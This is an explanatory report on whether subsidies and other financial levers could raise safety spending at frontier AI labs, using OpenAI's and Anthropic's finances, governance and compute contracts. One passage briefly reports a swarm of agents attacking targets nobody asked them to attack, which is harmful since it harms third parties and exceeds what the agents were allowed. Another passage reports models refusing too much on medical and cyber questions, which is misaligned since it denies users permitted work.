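# Financial incentives for safety at AI labs that run on investors' money

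## Which AI labs lose money, and what a financial lever acts on

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are all frontier labs. They spend much of their money on compute, the processing power they use to train models and run them for customers, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Their safety effort is the money, chips and staff time they put into making their models less likely to cause serious harm, through research, testing and safeguards.

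Governments that want companies to do more of something often pay them for it, or attach conditions to something the companies need. But some AI labs already spend billions of dollars a year more than they earn, and investors cover the gap. If a lab can lose $10 billion in three months and keep operating, it is unclear what a $50 million subsidy for safety research would change.

A financial lever may have very little to act on at an AI lab that loses money, but that depends on the lab and on what "lose" means, because people use the word for at least three different numbers.

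### Three kinds of loss at OpenAI

An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed revenue. A net loss also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of financial contracts the company has signed. Cash burn is how much more cash a company spends in a period than its business brings in. These three measures can differ by tens of billions of dollars in a single year.

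*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025. Revenue was $13.07 billion and costs were about $34 billion, so the operating loss was $20.92 billion. That loss includes staff pay in shares, which audited accounts treat as a cost. Research and development cost $19.18 billion, well over the company's revenue.

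Sources differ on the net loss. The accounts put it at $60.35 billion, while most coverage led with $38.5 billion, because the accounts assign $21.8 billion of the loss to other owners with stakes in the group and only the remainder to OpenAI itself. The difference between $60.35 billion and $20.92 billion comes mainly from a single non-cash charge of $41.55 billion, which OpenAI recorded when it converted to a for-profit company. Investors held rights that could turn into shares, those rights had become more valuable, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss to the company. Interest and other small items reduced the loss by about $2 billion.

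TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives a third figure, putting the loss without the one-off charge at "closer to $8 billion". The audited figures don't support that. Subtracting $41.55 billion from $60.35 billion leaves $18.8 billion, which is close to the operating loss. The operating loss is the figure to use when asking how OpenAI divides its money.

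The losses have grown since. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reported an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $10.1 billion in the second. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, gives a loss of about $13.5 billion for the same quarter with share-based pay included, on revenue of $10 billion. The $2.6 billion difference is presumably the share-based pay. Paying staff in shares uses no cash, so the smaller figure is a better guide to how long the money will last, while the larger one is closer to what the work costs the owners.

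OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, even though it expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion. At the 2026 rate of roughly $123 million a day, the $50 million subsidy would cover about ten hours of cash burn.

OpenAI can't be sure of raising its next round of money, either. It had just over $50 billion in assets at the end of 2025, almost half of it in cash, according to Zitron. Dina reports that in early December 2026 it was still trying to close a scaled-back funding round of $20 billion and had given investors more time. Dina adds that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

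### Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic reported a far larger net loss than OpenAI but is in much better financial shape. The prospectus for its public share sale shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), but its operating loss for those six months was only $693 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

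The reason is the same kind of charge that inflated OpenAI's 2025 loss. Anthropic had raised money by issuing convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a note starts out worth $100 and the shares behind it double in price, the note is then worth about $200, and the company must book the extra $100 as a loss even though it has paid out no money. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst profile of the company, puts Anthropic's valuation at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. The notes therefore became much more valuable, and the charge came to $72.4 billion. Other items outside the running of the business make up the remaining $7.7 billion or so.

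In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's first-half cash flow at positive $3.9 billion and calls the company profitable, on the grounds that the notes have in effect already become shares. "Profitable" is a little generous given the operating loss, but survival depends on cash, and Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion over the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra.

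Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion in the third quarter, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million. The company blamed $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and at a high price, plus $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without share-based pay and the donation-matching charges, it made $2.5 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*).

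Anthropic then listed on the stock market. It set the price at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and announced two days later that the sale of 1.127 billion shares had closed (Anthropic, 2026). Seven partners, including Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, had agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting stock, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. Together the two sales raised $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold stock. Anthropic already held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it now has roughly $250 billion, before fees and any cash gained or spent in the fourth quarter. It also has very large commitments to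 buy compute, with about $70 billion due within a year.

### Three financial positions

OpenAI is burning cash and depends on investors to keep operating at its present scale. To spend more on one thing, it must raise more money or spend less on something else. There is some sign of this in TechSpot's report that OpenAI shut down its video model Sora and moved away from several other projects to concentrate on its core products.

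Anthropic is near break-even and has large reserves. It used investors' money to get there and will use more to build data centres, but it can afford a research project costing $10 million or even $1 billion. If such a project doesn't happen, it's probably because the company lacks the chips or the people, or because managers think something else is more important.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are each funded by a profitable parent company. Oreskovic makes the same distinction, calling Anthropic the first "pure-play" maker of frontier models to go public, since Google and Meta have huge businesses in search and social media. It is hard to tell from Google's and Meta's company-wide accounts whether their AI work makes money. The deciding factor is how much money the parent's management chooses to give it.

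xAI is harder to place. It is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, as the Miami Herald reported shortly before SpaceX's own listing in June 2026. That listing raised $75 billion by Oreskovic's figure and $86.2 billion by Deutscher's. SpaceX also rents computers to Anthropic, a direct competitor of xAI, for $1.25 billion a month through 2029, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That is $15 billion a year. So xAI has a parent with other income, which puts it nearer to Google DeepMind than to OpenAI, but a good part of the parent's money came from investors that summer. It probably belongs somewhere between the two.

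A lab's financial position can also change quickly. AsiaOne's *Anthropic logged net loss of over $102b in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of about $8.1 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 (the headline is in Singapore dollars). In the first nine months of that year, its operations used $2 billion in cash. A subsidy designed then for an Anthropic short of cash would have taken effect when the company had more money than it could quickly spend.

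### Why a lab might do too little

The usual argument for paying a lab to do safety work is that the lab doesn't bear all the harm its models cause. It can charge for a more capable model, so it keeps much of the gain. If the model causes harm, the lab bears some of the loss through lawsuits and lost customers, but other people bear the rest, which economists call an externality. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore stop adding safeguards sooner than society would want.

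In its prospectus, as Sacra summarises it, Anthropic warns that liabilities from a catastrophe could exceed its insurance. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so any damage above what the company can pay falls on someone else. Anthropic also estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion. Presumably not all of those customers were dangerous, but enforcing the rules strictly would cost the company significant revenue.

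The worked examples all use the same invented lab. It spends $20 billion a year on research, including $400 million on safety effort. It has an operating loss of $10 billion, will owe no tax for six years, and discounts future money at 15% a year, so a dollar due in a year is worth about 87 cents to it today. The research budget is close to OpenAI's in 2025, but the $400 million is made up and is not an estimate of any real lab's spending.

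Say the example lab is considering an extra round of testing that costs $10 million and would prevent $30 million of expected harm, $6 million of it to the lab and $24 million to everyone else. The testing would leave society $20 million better off but the lab $4 million worse off, so the lab doesn't do it. A subsidy changes the decision once it covers more than $4 million, or 40% of the cost.

That calculation assumes the lab has enough cash to fund everything worth funding. If it doesn't, the testing has to return at least as much per dollar as the lab's other uses for the money. Suppose each dollar it puts into training a better model brings back $1.30. With $6 million in benefits from the testing, the lab will spend at most $4.6 million of its own money on it (6 divided by 1.3), and the subsidy has to cover the other $5.4 million, or 54% of the cost. So a cash-burning lab may need a larger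 subsidy than a rich one to do the same work.

The relevant quantity in both cases is the effective subsidy rate, which is what the lab gets for one more dollar of safety spending, valued when it spends the dollar. A fixed sum without conditions has an effective rate of zero, however large it is. If the example lab received such a sum of $100 million and divided it as it divides the rest of its research budget, $2 million would go to safety.

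Two things weaken the externality argument. Some safety work pays for itself, because business customers don't want a model that deletes their files or leaks their data. Some labs also have commitments beyond profit. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. These incentives reduce the shortfall in safety work but probably don't eliminate it, especially for rare and very large harms, where the lab bears the smallest share of the damage.

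### The levers, and how they can miss

Four kinds of lever could in principle close some of the gap. A tax credit lets a company subtract part of its spending on qualifying work from the tax it owes. A prize pays for a result after someone achieves it, whatever the work cost. Procurement terms make safety requirements part of the contract when a government or another large customer buys AI services. Conditions on compute tie a lab's access to chips, data-centre sites or public support to its safety practices.

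Any of these financial levers can cost a lot and change little. The test is additionality, the share of the subsidised work that would not have happened without the subsidy. Suppose a government pays 20% of all the example lab's safety spending, and the lab responds by raising that spending from $400 million to $420 million. The government pays $84 million for $20 million of extra work. Additionality is just under 5%, and each extra dollar of safety work costs the public $4.20.

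The other $64 million may not have been wasted, though, because the calculation assumes that the lab would have kept spending $400 million without help. A lab running short of cash might have cut its safety spending to $350 million, in which case the subsidy accounts for $70 million of the work and additionality is about 17%. Nobody can observe what the lab would have done, and last year's budget is a poor guide when a company's finances change this fast.

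A separate problem is relabelling, which means reporting existing or unrelated work under the subsidised heading without changing what anyone does. If the example lab decides that $100 million of ordinary reliability testing is now "safety", a 20% subsidy pays it an extra $20 million for the same work. The lab could do this honestly, because a good deal of work fits under either heading. Training that stops a model from following a hacker's instructions also makes it a better product, and guarding a model against theft protects both the public and the company's most valuable asset.

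Ordinary accounts don't help much in catching this. The OpenAI figures that Zitron published divide $34 billion of costs into cost of revenue, research and development, sales and marketing, and general administration, with no separate line for safety. A tax authority that wanted to pay for an increase in safety spending would first have to get the lab to say how much it was already spending.

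## Investors, founders and the mission: who sets a lab's priorities

Before a government pays a lab to raise its safety budget, it helps to know how the lab set its current budget. In the textbook account, managers spend money where it adds most to profit. A lab that runs on investors' money makes little or no profit, so its managers look instead at what the company will be worth when it next sells shares, privately or on the stock market.

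### Why the valuation matters more than this year's profit

The valuation determines how much of the company the owners give up for each dollar they raise. Suppose the example lab needs $10 billion to cover a year's losses. If investors value it at $100 billion after the deal, the existing owners give up 10% of the company. At $200 billion, they give up 5%. After three such years, the owners have given up 27% in the first case and 14% in the second.

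Most of a frontier lab's valuation depends on expected growth. The listing price valued Anthropic at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and the company made an operating loss that quarter. Investors who buy at that price must expect revenue to keep rising steeply, and most of that revenue comes from new models. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue.

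This makes delay very expensive. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic's revenue grew about 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026. If a hold-up had pushed the revenue curve back by six weeks, Anthropic would have brought in about $14.3 billion in the third quarter instead of $17.0 billion. This is a crude estimate of the loss and probably too high, because older models go on selling and a lab can make up some lost time. But even a third of the difference would be $900 million.

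The effect on the valuation can be larger still. If the example lab held back a model and investors cut its valuation from $100 billion to $95 billion, its owners would lose $5 billion on paper, about twelve times what the lab spends on safety in a year. A subsidy for testers' salaries would not reduce this loss.

The pressure is presumably weaker at Google DeepMind and Meta. Alphabet's and Meta's share prices also depend on search and advertising, and neither lab has to sell shares to keep operating. The pressure is strongest at OpenAI because it must keep raising money.

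### The allocation rule

A lab can put its next research dollar into safety or into making its models more capable. It does best, by its own lights, if it keeps adding safety spending until the last dollar is worth the same in either place:

commercial value of the last safety dollar + its value to the mission = what that dollar would earn in capability work

The commercial value of safety work includes retained customers, avoided lawsuits and easier hiring. Its value to the mission is how much of the company's money the people in charge would give up for the work's benefits to everyone else, which is zero at a company run only for its owners' benefit.

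Managers set the budget by arguing over headcount and chips, and no lab calculates it with a formula. But the rule still shows what would have to change for the budget to be different.

In the earlier testing example, a dollar spent on testing brings the lab 60 cents, while a dollar spent on capability work brings $1.30. The leaders' commitment to the mission has to make up the 70-cent difference. Each dollar of testing also prevents $2.40 of harm to others, so the lab will do the testing if its leaders value preventing a dollar of that harm as much as gaining at least 29 cents for the lab.

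With a 20% subsidy, the lab pays 80 cents for a dollar of testing. Those 80 cents would have earned $1.04 in capability work, so the mission now has to make up only 44 cents, which it does if the leaders count other people's losses at 18 cents on the dollar. A subsidy and a sense of mission can therefore substitute for each other, up to a point. If the leaders already count those losses at 50 cents on the dollar, they do the testing anyway, and the subsidy leads to no extra testing.

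### Lump sums and price cuts

Economists separate two effects of giving someone money. The income effect is how people change their behavior because they are richer, and the substitution effect is how they change it because one thing has become cheaper compared with another. A grant without conditions has only an income effect, while a subsidy for each dollar of safety work has both.

In the earlier example, a 20% subsidy cost the public $84 million and raised the lab's safety spending by $20 million, while the same $84 million without conditions would have added only about $1.7 million. The extra $20 million went to safety projects worth between $1.04 and $1.30 per dollar, which fell just short under the allocation rule before the subsidy and just qualified afterwards.

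Before the subsidy, the lab spent $400 million of its own money on safety. With the subsidy, it does $420 million of safety work but pays only $336 million of that itself. The subsidy covers the other $84 million, so safety work grows by $20 million and the lab saves $64 million. If the lab keeps its own research budget the same, the savings go to capability work, and a subsidy meant for safety would add about three times as much to capability research as to safety research. The lab might instead raise $64 million less from investors, but a lab in a race probably wouldn't.

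A credit paid only on spending above a baseline would avoid most of this, because the lab would get nothing for the first $400 million. It would also give labs a reason to dispute where the baseline is set.

These effects depend on how much cash the lab has. If investors become reluctant, the lab keeps only its best projects, and a dollar of capability work might then have to earn $2.00. Safety projects must meet the same threshold. A 20% subsidy lowers it for them to $1.60, which is still above the $1.30 they had to earn in better times. Returning to $1.30 would take a 35% subsidy. A lump sum helps more than usual when cash is short, because it eases the shortage directly and may save a safety team that managers were about to cut. But it has to be large relative to the shortage, and OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026.

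At a lab with huge reserves, like Anthropic after its listing, the income effect nearly disappears. In principle, such a lab already funds everything it thinks is worth more than it costs, so another $100 million changes nothing. A price cut still works, because with a 20% subsidy a project only has to be worth 80% of its cost. In practice, though, a rich lab is more likely to run short of chips and researchers than of cash, and a cash subsidy doesn't make up for what the lab could have earned by using a scarce chip elsewhere.

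At Google DeepMind or Meta's AI group, a tax break would go to the parent company. Whether it would lower the price the lab's managers face depends on how the parent budgets internally.

### What Anthropic told investors

The commercial term in the rule is hard to observe, but a company selling shares has to describe it. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) of a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against model theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It also warned that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect revenue growth, and that its directors' duties to the public may conflict with shareholders' financial interests and lower the value of the shares on sale.

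Besides warning investors about slower growth, Anthropic told them that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic listed among its core advantages a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives an example of how this might work. He writes that many recruits joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice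 because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

Neither set of statements is strong evidence. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus because it protects them if shareholders sue, and they describe their strengths as favourably as the law allows. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company.

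The two claims can both be true if they concern different parts of a lab's safety spending. Any well-run lab will fund the safety work that pays for itself. Spending beyond that point mainly protects people outside the lab, and it conflicts with shareholders' interests. A subsidy is useful only for this additional spending, but it's hard to tell from outside the lab where it starts.

Investors could in theory pay less for the company's shares because it cares about later earnings. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that the public benefit status might lead some of them to discount the stock. But the shares opened 34% above the offer price, according to EconoTimes. That doesn't rule out a discount, since nobody knows what the price would have been for an ordinary company with the same revenue. It does mean that investors who had been told about the delay, the duties and the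 risk of extinction still wanted more shares than they could get at $83.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

The mission term depends on who is in charge, which is complicated at Anthropic. The company has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says on the first page that the directors' duty extends to people the company materially affects. This duty allows directors to choose safety over profit, but they decide how much weight to give each, so the important power is the power to choose directors.

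Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and the trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The seven co-founders control the other three seats. Through a company they own together, they hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Selling more stock to the public doesn't dilute this share, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If a majority of the remaining founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes generally follow those of the public shareholders.

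Outside investors have very little say. Buyers of the public shares have one vote per share, but they can't outvote the founders. The strategic partners, mostly business partners that bought in before or alongside the listing, hold non-voting stock, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors used to have more formal power. In early October 2026, the voting preferred shareholders still elected one director of their own, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026).

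Employees other than the founders also hold a special class of stock. It has no financial value and carries votes only on certain limited matters, but those votes could be decisive. Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. Employees also own ordinary stock, so they would have a large financial stake in the share price when settling a dispute between the founders and the trust.

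The trust also has less day-to-day power than its four board seats suggest. According to Popular AI, it has no authority over management or strategy, so it acts mainly through the directors it appoints. In early October one of its four seats was vacant, which left three trust-appointed directors and three others, and the chief executive had the power to break a tie. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public.

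Stokel-Walker quotes Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, who calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character and notes that the founders helped pick the first ones. Frazier also found no explicit requirement in the prospectus that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model, so that decision may rest with management unless the board steps in.

### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI

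OpenAI has a simpler structure on paper. It became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of it. Stokel-Walker describes an agreement with California's attorney general under which the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. Anthropic's trust can appoint and remove only four of that company's seven directors.

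Under the agreement, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also order changes to safety procedures and stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Frazier found no power this specific in Anthropic's prospectus. Normally, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

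There are two reasons to doubt how independent the foundation would be in a dispute. It gains $26 billion on paper whenever OpenAI's value rises by $100 billion, whereas Anthropic's trustees are supposed to gain nothing if Anthropic's value rises. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, says it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in that position. OpenAI has tried to limit the overlap. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

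In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which then had full legal control, fired the CEO, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave and investors applied heavy pressure. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him left. The episode shows that a board with full legal control can still lose to employees and investors acting together. A lab that needs a new funding round is more exposed to such pressure than one with $250 billion in hand. The episode doesn't show whether a board can stop a dangerous model, because an independent review found that the firing was caused by a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety.

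### Do investors crowd out the mission?

On one view, investors gradually come to set a lab's priorities. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls a race between unregulated companies for market share and investors' cash "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". On another view, a lab can take investors' money and keep its mission, provided the founders keep voting control. The Information reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes to help insulate its leaders from outside shareholders.

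OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases before their planned listings don't fit the idea that investors crowd out the mission, which implies that the lab most in need of investors would be the least careful. OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk and that only trusted testers would get the strongest cyber capabilities at first. It also warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes Anthropic going the other way at about the same time. After customers complained that its models refused too much, Anthropic adjusted the safeguards to intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% less often per session on cybersecurity for some users.

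This comparison has problems. A safeguard that blocks fewer harmless questions about medicine isn't necessarily weaker. OpenAI had also just been through a serious incident in which a swarm of its agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, so it had reasons to be careful unrelated to its investors. Still, the pressure on Anthropic came from customers, and the founders' votes don't protect them from that. If companies stop paying for a model that refuses too often, the lab loses revenue even if its founders control the board.

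Competitors are a similar problem. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up, partly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He proposed three steps. Each lab would let outside evaluators work inside the company, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two depend on other companies and governments.

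Founders who control their company could in principle slow down whenever they like. Amodei's explanation for not doing more alone in effect concerns the right-hand side of the allocation rule, which is what a dollar earns in capability work. Part of that return comes from taking customers from rivals or not losing customers to them. Suppose this part is 30 cents of the example lab's $1.30. If all the labs slow down together, it disappears, and safety projects have to beat only $1.00. This affects the lab's choice as much as a 23% subsidy would, at no cost to the government. Amodei makes the point less formally, writing that coordination would let labs gain time without losing their commercial advantage.

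Karpf is suspicious of this because Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. The leader does gain most from a slowdown that freezes everyone in place. But Altman and Musk, who run competing labs, also responded favourably to the essay, and they would have had little reason to if the plan simply locked in Anthropic's lead. Still, they could welcome the essay without committing to slow down.

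A better test is whether Anthropic has made a large sacrifice on its own. Some evidence that it had came in November 2026, when Amodei revealed that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure it against theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had forced the decision and that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay. This is almost certainly the delay that Anthropic had already mentioned in its prospectus. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That seems right, because Anthropic makes most of its revenue from models less than six months old.

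The delay counts against the idea that public shareholders would prevent such delays. It also goes somewhat beyond what Mowshowitz expected in October, when he read the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down by itself. But it doesn't clearly show that founder control made the difference. Anthropic had plenty of cash and too few chips, so it could wait, and postponing a training run may have freed some chips for paying customers. It also had commercial reasons to protect the model from theft.

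Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. He describes this as a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. It's a small step for a company that told investors it would lose to its rivals without this kind of self-improvement. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan.

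Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz writes in the December essay that the company sometimes accepts a near-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. His earlier piece, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), likewise describes both "bold stands" and choices he found deeply disappointing. This mixed record is roughly what the allocation rule would predict for a lab whose leaders give some, but not full, weight to other people's losses.

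Founder control allows such choices but doesn't make them likely. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also have special voting rights, which protect whatever the founder cares about. Those rights also don't free a company from its financial commitments. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of infrastructure spending, according to EconoTimes, or about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. It can pay its suppliers only if it grows enormously, no matter who elects the board. The plans that investors' money made possible therefore push the company towards growth, even if investors never cast a deciding vote.

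Giving outside evaluators access is the clearest case of labs doing more without being paid for it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

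A government subsidy for embedded evaluators that year would probably have had little or no additional effect at these two labs. They may still have acted under outside pressure, since a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry, and both companies were preparing to sell shares while politicians discussed new rules. Hosting six visitors also costs a lab almost no money. The lab gives up secrecy and some control over what the public learns about its mistakes, and a subsidy tied to spending wouldn't have compensated it for either.

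## Chips and researchers: the two scarce inputs

Money helps a safety team only once the lab has turned it into chips and researchers. In most industries, a company with cash can buy more of what it needs, but a frontier lab can run short of both even with plenty of money in the bank. Anthropic had to rent chips at short notice in the third quarter of 2026 despite its huge reserves.

### Signing for chips years ahead

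A lab has to order most of its compute long before it knows how much it will need. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic arranges capacity years before it can tell how much revenue that capacity will produce, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic loses customers to competitors if it orders too little, and may be unable to pay if it orders too much. It therefore plans around a slow-growth scenario near the 10th percentile and expects demand to be higher about nine times out of ten, so this caution normally leaves it short of chips.

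The contracts are hard to get out of because suppliers borrow against them. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started yet (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies own the buildings and chips, and Anthropic's promise to pay lets them finance the construction. A lender would value that promise much less if Anthropic could withdraw it.

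Anthropic's customers commit to far less spending than Anthropic has committed to for compute. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $265.6 billion to $900.9 billion because they count different things and because the overall total rose as the company amended its prospectus.

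The narrowest total, $276.2 billion, covers minimum payments to three cloud companies. Anthropic owes these minimums even if it never uses the capacity. Google's is the largest at $121.3 billion, while Amazon's is $110.0 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The figure of $265.6 billion in "fixed or guaranteed" payments is probably an earlier version of the same minimum. Google's part was about $111 billion in the October draft, which Parekh (2026) broke down by supplier in *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit*. It has since risen by about $10 billion, roughly the difference between the two totals.

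*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives a second figure, $417 billion, for future compute and infrastructure leases that start in 2026 or 2027 and last between one and 20 years. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.

The wider totals include more cloud services and leased chips. Kahn put the total at up to $750 billion, and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. An amended filing of 2 November gave $895.4 billion, and another on 10 November gave $900.9 billion. The smaller totals are mostly parts of the larger ones, so adding them would count the same contracts twice.

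Not all of the $900.9 billion is firm. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the 2 November total was for arrangements that someone could still cancel or that depended on a condition, such as the supplier finding finance or a building. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's agreement with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure the lease on its facility. Without all such arrangements, the total is roughly $680 billion. Anthropic can therefore have both too many obligations and too few chips, because it may have planned on capacity that a supplier never delivers.

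For next year's budget, the timing of the payments matters more than the total. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. The $70.7 billion is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is much easier to leave. Between May and October 2026, the two companies signed a series of deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini. Cape Fear Advisors puts the price at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, so the $1.25 billion a month reported earlier probably covered only part of the arrangement. Either company can end the deals on 90 days' notice once initial periods run out in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as early as possible, it would stop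 paying for one part in early April and the other by the end of May.

Flexible capacity costs more than capacity under a multi-year contract. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second, partly because of its short-term rentals. SpaceX, which owns xAI, also has the right to cancel and could decide that it wants its chips back.

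OpenAI's comparable figure is a plan, not a total of signed contracts. A July 2026 presentation put its spending on compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. In February, OpenAI had told investors it was aiming for about $600 billion. Some of the increase may reflect a broader definition, since the earlier figure covered only compute. OpenAI still lowered its cash-burn forecast for the period from about $305 billion to $278 billion, because partners are paying for much of the construction. The planned spending averages $171 billion a year, compared with the revenue of about $36 billion that OpenAI expected in 2026.

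### What a chip costs when a customer wants it

Once a lab has signed a contract like this, it owes the money however it uses the chips. Using a chip for safety means giving up the work the chip would otherwise have done, and the chip's price is a poor measure of that work's value.

In the earlier example, the lab could spend $10 million on a round of testing that was worth $6 million to it. Suppose $6 million of the cost is for chips, at the contract price, and $4 million is for staff. If demand is weak and the chips would otherwise sit idle, using them costs the lab nothing extra. The testing then adds only $4 million to the lab's costs and is worth $6 million, so the lab should do it without a subsidy.

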